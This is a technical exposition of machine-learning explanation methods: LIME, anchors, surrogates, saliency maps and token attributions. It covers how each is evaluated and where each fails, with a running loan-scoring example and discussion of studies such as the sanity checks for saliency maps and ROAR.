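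Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict what a model would do on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On census data, after one explanation, students with LIME made predictions for 89 per cent of the cases and were right in 68 per cent of those. Students with an anchor made predictions for only 43 per cent but were always right, and they took less than half as long per case. Out of 100 cases, students would make roughly 61 correct predictions and 28 wrong ones with LIME, and 43 correct ones and none wrong with anchors. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong belief about the model would be harmful.

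Other results were closer. With one explanation on data about reoffending, both groups were correct about 98 per cent of the time. With two explanations on the census data, the LIME group did slightly better, at 90 per cent against 87 per cent.

Anchors are least helpful for people near a decision boundary, who are also the most likely to want advice on what to change. The census model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction, so the rule applied to hardly anybody else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful for such people.

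### Global surrogates and the COMPAS dispute

A global surrogate imitates the black box over all its inputs. For example, an analyst might train a small decision tree on a neural network's predictions and then read the tree. This avoids having to choose a neighbourhood, but a model simple enough to read usually can't match the black box on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that users can't tell where such a surrogate is faithful and so draw wrong conclusions from it.

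Even a surrogate with high average fidelity can miss what makes a model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical outcomes. Some agreed closely with a network but did not reproduce its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A surrogate can even match every prediction while using the wrong inputs. Suppose the lender's records contain four equally common kinds of applicant:

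| Region | Utilisation | Missed payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| North | 0 | No | 0.1 |
| South | 1 | No | 0.3 |
| South | 0 | Yes | 0.1 |

The surrogate −0.2 + 0.5u + 0.3m + 0.3 × (1 if north) gives all four scores exactly. Someone reading it would conclude that the lender adds 0.3 to the score of everyone in the north, but the loan formula doesn't use region. The surrogate has no interaction term, and in these records the region term happens to make up the difference. For an applicant unlike those in the records, a northerner with full utilisation and a clean record, the surrogate gives 0.6 and the formula gives 0.3.

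Rudin disputes ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS depends on race. ProPublica based that conclusion on a linear surrogate, so the same objection applies. If COMPAS responds to age and criminal history in a way that a linear model can't fit, race could get a coefficient for the same reason that region did, since race is correlated with both.

The objection shows that ProPublica's inference was unreliable, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. Fisher and colleagues' range of good imitations is consistent with COMPAS either using race or ignoring it, and fitting more surrogates to the same records can't settle which is true. Anyone who had the formula, or who could submit invented defendants identical except for race, could test whether COMPAS uses race directly.

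The charge of unfairness also rests on evidence that doesn't require the linear surrogate. Anyone can compare COMPAS's predictions with what happened later and confirm that the rate of false alarms was higher for black defendants. These unequal errors would be a reason for concern even if the formula never used race, though they don't show which inputs produced them.

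## Saliency maps

LIME estimates how a model responds to changes near one case by querying it with altered copies. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate the response to very small changes directly. This gives one number per pixel for a photograph, or one per token for text. Shading a photograph's pixels by these numbers produces a saliency map, meant to show which parts of the picture influenced the output most.

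### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Let F(x) be a network's score for one class, such as "dog", when the input is x. The simplest map uses the gradient, which is the list of F's slopes with respect to the inputs:

M(x) = |∂F(x)/∂x|

A pixel in a saliency map is bright if a tiny change to that pixel in the input image would change the model's score a lot. Software for training networks already calculates similar gradients, so it can also calculate the ones needed for the map.

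If we let m take any value between 0 and 1, the slope of the loan formula is 0.2 + 0.6m for utilisation and 0.6u for missed payments. Applicant A has both inputs equal to 1, so the gradient there is 0.8 for utilisation and 0.6 for missed payments.

The gradient can be zero for an input that matters a lot. Suppose the lender caps every score at 0.85. A would score 0.9 without the cap, so a tiny change in either input leaves the capped score at 0.85, and both slopes are zero. Yet A scores 0.75 more than somebody with no card debt and a clean record. Researchers call this problem saturation.

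Gradients of deep networks can also be noisy, which makes the map look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture N times and averages the gradients:

M(x) = (1/N) Σ ∂F(x + gᵢ)/∂x

where each gᵢ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. For the uncapped loan formula the average is still 0.8 and 0.6, because the slopes are straight-line functions of the inputs and the noise cancels out.

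One variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the noisy gradients before averaging them. Another, VarGrad, takes their variance, so it measures how much a slope changes, regardless of its size. In the additive loan model −0.05 + 0.5u + 0.3m, the slopes are constant, so VarGrad gives both inputs zero even though they determine the whole score.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients get around saturation by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

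IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The baseline represents missing information. For images, it is often a black picture. The software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps.

For A and a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through imaginary applicants with u = m = α. The slope for utilisation is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5, and the slope for missed payments is 0.6α, which averages 0.3. Both inputs rise by 1 along the line, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0.3. They add up to 0.8, which is A's score of 0.9 minus the baseline's score of 0.1. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference. With the cap, the attributions become 0.47 and 0.28, which add up to 0.75, even though the plain gradient at A is zero.

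Changing the baseline changes the answer:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card debt, clean record (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Average applicant (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Full utilisation, clean record (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.600 |
| No card debt, missed payment (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0 |

With the average applicant as the baseline, the attributions equal A's Shapley values, although no real applicant could have missed half a payment, as this baseline has. An input gets an attribution of zero when A and the baseline share its value, because the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel in an image an attribution of zero, even in a picture of a black cat.

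### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM works with a hidden layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters and produces feature maps, which are grids that record where in the picture a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last such layer and gives each one a weight equal to its average gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M(x) = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

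where the first sum runs over all Z squares of the grid. Suppose one square has an activity of 2 on a feature map for fur, whose weight is 0.5, and an activity of 1 on a feature map for metal, whose weight is −0.3. It gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. ReLU then turns negative totals into zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. The grid is coarse. If it has 7 × 7 squares and the picture has 224 × 224 pixels, each square covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the map consists of soft blobs.

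Occlusion slides a grey patch across the picture and records how far the score drops at each position, which requires no gradients. In the loan example, setting A's utilisation to zero lowers the score by 0.8, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.4, but removing both lowers the score by only 0.8, because each single removal also eliminates the interaction.

Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for each position of the covering patch. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on eight image classifiers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM took between 21 and 32 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients took half a second, and occlusion took 11 seconds.

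### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows which pixels are influential but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same map for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so neither map shows why the picture should count as a dog and not as a musical instrument. She accepts that maps can help find the parts of a picture that a classifier ignores, but she objects to the common practice of publishing maps only for the correct class. Readers who see a highlighted dog next to the label "dog" will find the map convincing, and they can't know that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as good.

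The loan example has the same gap. The model −0.5 + 0.8u + 0.6m has no interaction, but it gives A the same score and gradient as the loan formula, so A's map would be identical for both.

A saliency map may be wrong even about which pixels are influential. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers developed several ways to check this, mainly using convolutional networks.

### Randomising weights and labels

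An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In the first of two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

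They also trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be showing how digits relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

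The signs of the integrated gradients attributions became random almost as soon as the top layers' weights did, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But many maps show only absolute values, and in those the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiply slopes by pixel values. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the digit appears whatever the slopes are.

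Adebayo and colleagues also explain why maps so often trace edges. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neurons in the surrounding 3 × 3 area are on. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a plain stretch of sky, so the gradient is too, but both change at the edge of a bird. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

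Critics question how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that its outcome depends on the pictures and the task. In one experiment, each picture contained a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to name one or the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label. Both also gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures.

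Passing the weight test isn't strong evidence either. A method that scattered dots over the picture, using the network's weights to seed a random number generator, would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a network with built-in maps and takes the low similarity as a sign that the maps show what the network uses, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

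### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the classifier does. However, classifiers are not normally trained on such images, and this alone can lower their accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

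Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), always includes this second step. They ranked the pixels of every training and test picture with each method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five new networks on each version. With three collections of photographs and 18 ways to rank the pixels, this required hundreds of altered datasets. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. These are the results for ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed:

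| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 69.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared applied to the gradient | 11.1% |
| VarGrad applied to the gradient | 10.4% |

Removing the pixels that the popular methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Only the squared and variance versions did much better than chance, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. They noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

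That observation points to a weakness of the test. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels but not a solid block of them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD, a related test designed to keep the altered pictures realistic, have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fits this finding. The paper's own maps scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, but the scores were similar once the researchers blurred the paper's maps.

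*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the retrained network new cues about the correct answer. If a map traces the outline of a dog, blanking out those pixels leaves a dog-shaped gap that the network can learn to recognize, so an accurate map could score worse than a random one.

More basically, the retrained network isn't the one that the map describes. ROAR measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels contain. It can miss an input that the original model relies on, just as retraining a loan model without one of the two credit bureaus' figures can. VarGrad, which does well on ROAR, can find the pixels that contain the object and still give zero to inputs that the model relies on completely, as in the additive loan model.

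### Locating disease on X-rays

Doctors can mark where a disease appears on a scan, and a saliency map can be compared with those marks. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues made this comparison for seven saliency methods and ten common findings on chest X-rays. All seven consistently located the findings less well than radiologists did, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM trailed radiologists most on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a method that works on a coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident.

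A map may score poorly on this test because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relied on something other than the disease. If a network detected a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly. Because the test measures whether maps agree with radiologists, it can show that a hospital shouldn't use them to locate disease, but not which methods are faithful to the network.

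### Finding shortcuts

People often want saliency maps to catch a network that has learned a shortcut, such as a label printed on a scan. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps can do this by building networks with known shortcuts. One network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training picture of a child before puberty, so the network learned to associate the tag with that age group. They counted a network as defective if adding the tag to other pictures changed the prediction to the tagged class more than 85 per cent of the time. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

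They then compared maps by visual similarity, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a defective network highlights only the tag.

| Comparison (bone age, hospital tag) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network and the same ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
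| Defective and sound networks, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a defect. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps didn't reveal the defect when the pictures had no tag. The results are less clear than that suggests, because for three of the four methods the defective network's maps were only weakly similar to the other network's. But an engineer who has only one network can't make this comparison, and a difference wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

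They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model. Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a defective classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The medians were the same among people who had been warned. Only one method brought the rating down to 2, and it measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the analyst has defined beforehand, such as "stripes".

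*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Even so, saliency maps succeed most clearly when the shortcut is visible and someone already suspects it. An analyst who suspects a hospital tag or a watermark can collect images that contain it and check whether the maps highlight it for the relevant class. LIME exposed the snow behind the wolves under similar conditions.

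Shortcuts are harder to detect with a saliency map when they have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A map can highlight a label that the scanner prints on the image, but if the scanner changes the sharpness or contrast of the whole image, there is no particular place to highlight. Maps are mainly useful for finding features to test. Once an analyst suspects that a network relies on a label, pasting the label onto other images and checking the predictions is a more direct test than any map.

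### Vision transformers

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use attention so that each patch can draw on information from others. Researchers designed most of the methods above for convolutional networks, so earlier rankings of them may not apply to transformers.

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the best saliency methods for one network are also the best for others. They compared the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven newer designs on the same 1,000 photographs. On the common test of whether a map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, the rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked in the same order for every network.

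That test is very easy, because the box usually fills most of the picture and even a random pixel lands in it about 60 per cent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what share of a map's total brightness lay within the object's exact outline:

| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest pixel in the box | Grad-CAM: brightness on the object | VarGrad: brightness on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
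| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 93% | 56% | 40% |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 100% | 51% | 39% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (simplified attention) | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% | 18% |

Grad-CAM scores perfectly on the easy test with Swin-B, yet half of its brightness lies outside the object. With EfficientViT-B2, it does worse than chance on the same test. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's simplified attention, which spreads information so evenly over the grid that Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place.

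Stability also varied with the design. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. On ViT-B/16, tiny changes in the picture altered its maps about 90 times as much as on ResNet-50. Attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information from layer to layer, gave the most stable maps on ViT-B/16. But these maps were nearly uniform, and a uniform map can be stable without being informative. Their brightest pixels were in the box only 64 per cent of the time.

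Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness with a standard correlation test, which blanks out random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's score drops more for sets that the map marks as important. The average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, where 1 would be ideal, and the test could not distinguish the 11 methods that run on all the networks. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the picture. Networks cope well with scattered gaps, so such small changes may reveal little about any method. Larger sets might have separated the methods.

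The study's networks differ in size as well as design, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may account for some of the differences. Brightness on the object also has the same weakness as agreement with radiologists, since a network may rely on the background. Still, the results show that a map's success on ResNet-50 is poor evidence of how it will perform on newer networks.

Newer studies often return to deletion tests without retraining, because retraining a large model for every method would take too much computation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results depend on how many pixels the tester changes at once, what replaces them, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one.

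### Tokens in language models

A chatbot's answer depends on the tokens in its prompt, and researchers score these in much the same way as pixels. They choose a target, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular next token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes three standard methods:

- Input × gradient. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The method multiplies these numbers by the slopes of the target, and adding up the products gives one score per token.
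- Occlusion. A placeholder replaces one token or a group of tokens, and the score is the drop in the target.
- ReAgent. This works like occlusion but uses plausible alternatives instead of a placeholder, so the altered text still reads like normal text.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.1 when a placeholder replaces "France". The occlusion score of "France" is then log 0.8 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.1. Input × gradient requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. They can still use occlusion if the company reveals the probabilities.

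Nobody knows the correct scores for a real prompt, so evaluators again remove the top-ranked parts and measure the effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measures disruption by replacing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, which should sharply lower the probability of the correct next token. It measures recovery by replacing all the other embeddings instead, which should leave that probability high. Models that take both pictures and text need a mixed procedure. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) alters the picture itself but replaces words in the question with padding. It makes these changes in at most 20 groups, because removing tokens one at a time would require a separate run of the model for each.

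Some of these measures can favor a method because its scores are higher, even if it ranks the tokens no better. In a "soft" test, evaluators keep each token with a probability that depends on its score. Suppose the probability equals the score, and one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 while another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2.4 tokens on average and the second only 1.2. The model predicts better with more of the text, so the test favors the first method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this bias and corrects it by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

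*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a more general criticism. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effect of changing the input, and only if the changed input is of a kind that appeared in the model's training. It argues that gradients fail the first condition, because they describe tiny changes while people want to know the effect of removing whole words. In the loan formula, A's gradient predicts that removing both utilisation and the missed payment will lower the score by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, to below zero, but the real drop is 0.8. Occlusion fails the second condition, because ordinary language models aren't trained on text with words blanked out. A developer could fix that by including such text in the training data, but not for a model that somebody else has already trained.

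Most recent evaluations come from researchers proposing their own method, and that method usually wins. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that HETA came first on all five measures in one comparison. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removed sentences from prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and its method won all 40 tests on two sets of questions. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which covers a model that answers questions about pictures, describes its maps as on par with the alternatives or better. The studies use different models, texts and ways of removing information, so they don't establish an overall ranking. Nishankar and colleagues were not proposing a method, but they tested only image classifiers.

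*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that, in models that detect hate speech, integrated gradients picked out a few explicitly toxic words, and masking those words greatly reduced the models' accuracy. But the method overlooked other words that carried the meaning through context. *DMDIntel* treats this as a fault of integrated gradients. The narrow map could also be a correct description of models that react mainly to slurs. It would then be useful to a developer, because such a model would miss polite hate speech and flag people who quote an insult to report it. The developer could check this by keeping the slurs, changing the context around them, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

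## What a partial explanation can establish about a model

Saliency maps, local surrogates and Shapley values each describe part of what a model does. Rudin argues that any such explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. Such a model makes a prediction for every case, so at least one prediction must differ from the black box's unless the two are equivalent. But many partial explanations don't make a prediction for every case. "The score never falls as utilisation rises" and "the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and a utilisation of at least 0.5" are both true of the whole loan formula, although they don't determine most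 scores. Rudin's conclusion therefore holds for surrogates but not for guarantees or sufficient rules.

She also argues that people can't trust an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Suppose an outsider imitates the lender with the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment and a utilisation of at least 0.3". The rule wrongly refuses a tenth of all applicants, those with a missed payment and a utilisation between 0.3 and 0.5. Its approvals always match the lender's, but 29 per cent of its refusals are wrong. Someone who knew where these errors were could safely rely on the rule everywhere else, but if they knew only the figure of 90 per cent, they couldn't be sure of it for any applicant.

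Philosophers of science reply more broadly that an account can be partly false and still help people understand something. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas, but it still helps explain why pressure rises when a sealed container gets hot. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) similarly treat explanations as simplifications that are accurate enough to be useful. But physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressures, whereas people who use LIME usually don't know where its approximation fails.

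Rudin prefers to call these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The loan example supports her, since the average effect of utilisation, 0.5, accurately summarises the formula but isn't the effect for any applicant.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, can all be written as one procedure. Each fits a linear model g to the black box f over altered copies of a case x₀, by minimising

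E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where ξ is the random noise that produces the copies and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on one copy. The methods differ only in the noise and in ℓ.

LIME and Kernel SHAP compare the scores of f and g. For the gradient methods, ℓ is the squared difference between the slopes of f and g. Since g is linear, it has the same slope everywhere, and the slope that minimizes the average squared difference is the mean slope of f over the copies. SmoothGrad reports this mean. If the noise shrinks to zero, the result is the plain gradient. If the method multiplies all the inputs by the same random number between 0 and 1 instead of adding noise, the result is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

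These are the results for applicant A, who has u = 1 and m = 1, when "removing" an input means setting it to zero:

| Method | Altered copies of A | What g has to match | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny changes | Slopes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to each input | Slopes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | One input removed at a time | Scores | 0.8 | 0.6 |
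| Integrated gradients | Both inputs shrunk by the same factor | Slopes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of inputs removed | Scores | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These numbers are all correct. Utilisation has a slope of 0.8 near A and an average slope of 0.5 between zero and A.

Some methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, don't fit this scheme. Han and colleagues add that LIME as first proposed isn't true function approximation either, because its surrogate can take binary inputs while the black box takes continuous ones.

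One consequence is what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best linear model. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. For the loan formula, d is 0.15. In any linear model of u and m, the scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula's totals are 1.0 and 0.4, so the errors at these four points must make up the difference of 0.6, and at least one must be 0.15 or more. A's gradient corresponds to the linear model −0.5 + 0.8u + 0.6m, which is exact for everyone with a missed payment but gives −0.5 instead of 0.1 for someone with no card debt and no missed payments.

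If the black box is linear, d is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues propose testing whether a method, given a linear model, returns that model's weights. With continuous inputs, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and a variant of LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input's value. In the additive loan model −0.05 + 0.5u + 0.3m, integrated gradients attribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to utilisation for applicant B, whose utilisation is 0.6. That is the wrong answer for somebody who wants the slope, 0.5, but it is the amount B's utilisation contributes to the score.

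The choice of neighbourhood also affects which method performs best in a comparison. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each method ranked lowest and scored the method by how little the prediction changed. When they set these inputs to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients were among the best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The deletion tests for saliency maps probably favour some methods for the same reason.

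### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They worried when two methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

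To quantify these concerns, Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement between two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs in the same position, and sign agreement only those with the same sign. For B, the gradient is 0.8 for utilisation and 0.36 for the missed payment, while the Shapley values are 0.065 and 0.165. With k = 2, feature and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement is 0 because the two explanations rank the inputs in opposite orders.

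They then compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. On a neural network that imitated COMPAS, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with input × gradient, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues' scheme predicts this split, because the first pair adds noise to the input and the second multiplies the input by noise.

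On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. This measure, called rank agreement, is strict because inserting one new word at the top and moving the rest down reduces it to zero. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when ranking whole segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

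Another 25 people, from universities and companies, looked at conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and input × gradient in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

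The samples are small, but few of these reasons concern the model being explained. Relying on intuition is especially risky, because an analyst who kept whichever explanation looked sensible would have rejected a correct one showing that asthma lowered the pneumonia model's predicted risk.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach by training models so that explanation methods agree more. But agreement doesn't make an explanation suitable for a particular question. For example, integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP both give A's utilisation 0.5, but this isn't the slope at A.

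Explanations can also conflict when equally good models use different inputs, such as two versions of the loan formula that rely on different credit bureaus. A ranking of inputs by importance that is accurate for both models has to change with the arbitrary choice between them, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong for one model or leave the two inputs unranked. The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict for strongly correlated inputs.

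### When an explanation narrows down the model

An explanation can be correct and still be useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, propose a formal test of usefulness. It starts with the set of functions the model might be, given what the user already knows. A's score rules out every function that gives A a different score, and the explanation then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the remaining set less complex.

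Counting the functions wouldn't work, since the sets are usually infinite. Günther and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure chance. To calculate it, draw n random cases and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function in the set that best matches the labels, and average label × output over the cases. The complexity is the expected result over many repetitions:

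Rₙ(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)]

where σᵢ is the label of case xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

A faithful explanation can still fail this test. "The model gave you 0.9" is a faithful explanation of A's score, but A already knew the score, so it rules out no further models. The gradient of a decision tree rules out slightly more. It is zero almost everywhere, so it excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly at the case, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

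If A knows that the model is linear, the score and the gradient determine it completely. Now suppose A knows only that the model is smooth, and treat m as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1. Then the model could be any of the functions

f(u, m) + k × um(1 − u)²

where f is the loan formula and k is between −2 and 2. The extra term and both of its slopes are zero at u = 1, so all these functions give A the same score of 0.9 and the same gradient of 0.8 and 0.6. But B's score is 0.58 + 0.096k, which ranges from 0.39 to 0.77. Some of the functions approve B and others refuse.

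Günther and colleagues use the same freedom to prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They start with the function that best fits the coin tosses and bend it near A until it has the right score and gradient there. The bend can be so narrow that it contains none of the sampled cases, so the function fits the coin tosses as well as before. Gradients are uninformative even for a model that is almost a straight line if it may contain tiny, steep ripples, because the gradient then describes a ripple.

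A limit on how steep the model can be makes the gradient informative only if the slopes also change slowly. Suppose the lender guarantees that, for people with a missed payment, the slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of utilisation. Following A's slope from a utilisation of 1 down to B's 0.6 gives an estimated score of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.58. B's actual score can differ from this by at most ½ × 1 × 0.4² = 0.08, so it is between 0.50 and 0.66. With this guarantee, A's explanation is enough to prove that the lender refuses B. If the slope could change by up to 2 per unit, the range would be 0.42 to 0.74, and the explanation would not show whether the lender refuses B. A developer could also limit the guarantee to inputs within a certain distance of A, by reporting how much the gradient varies there.

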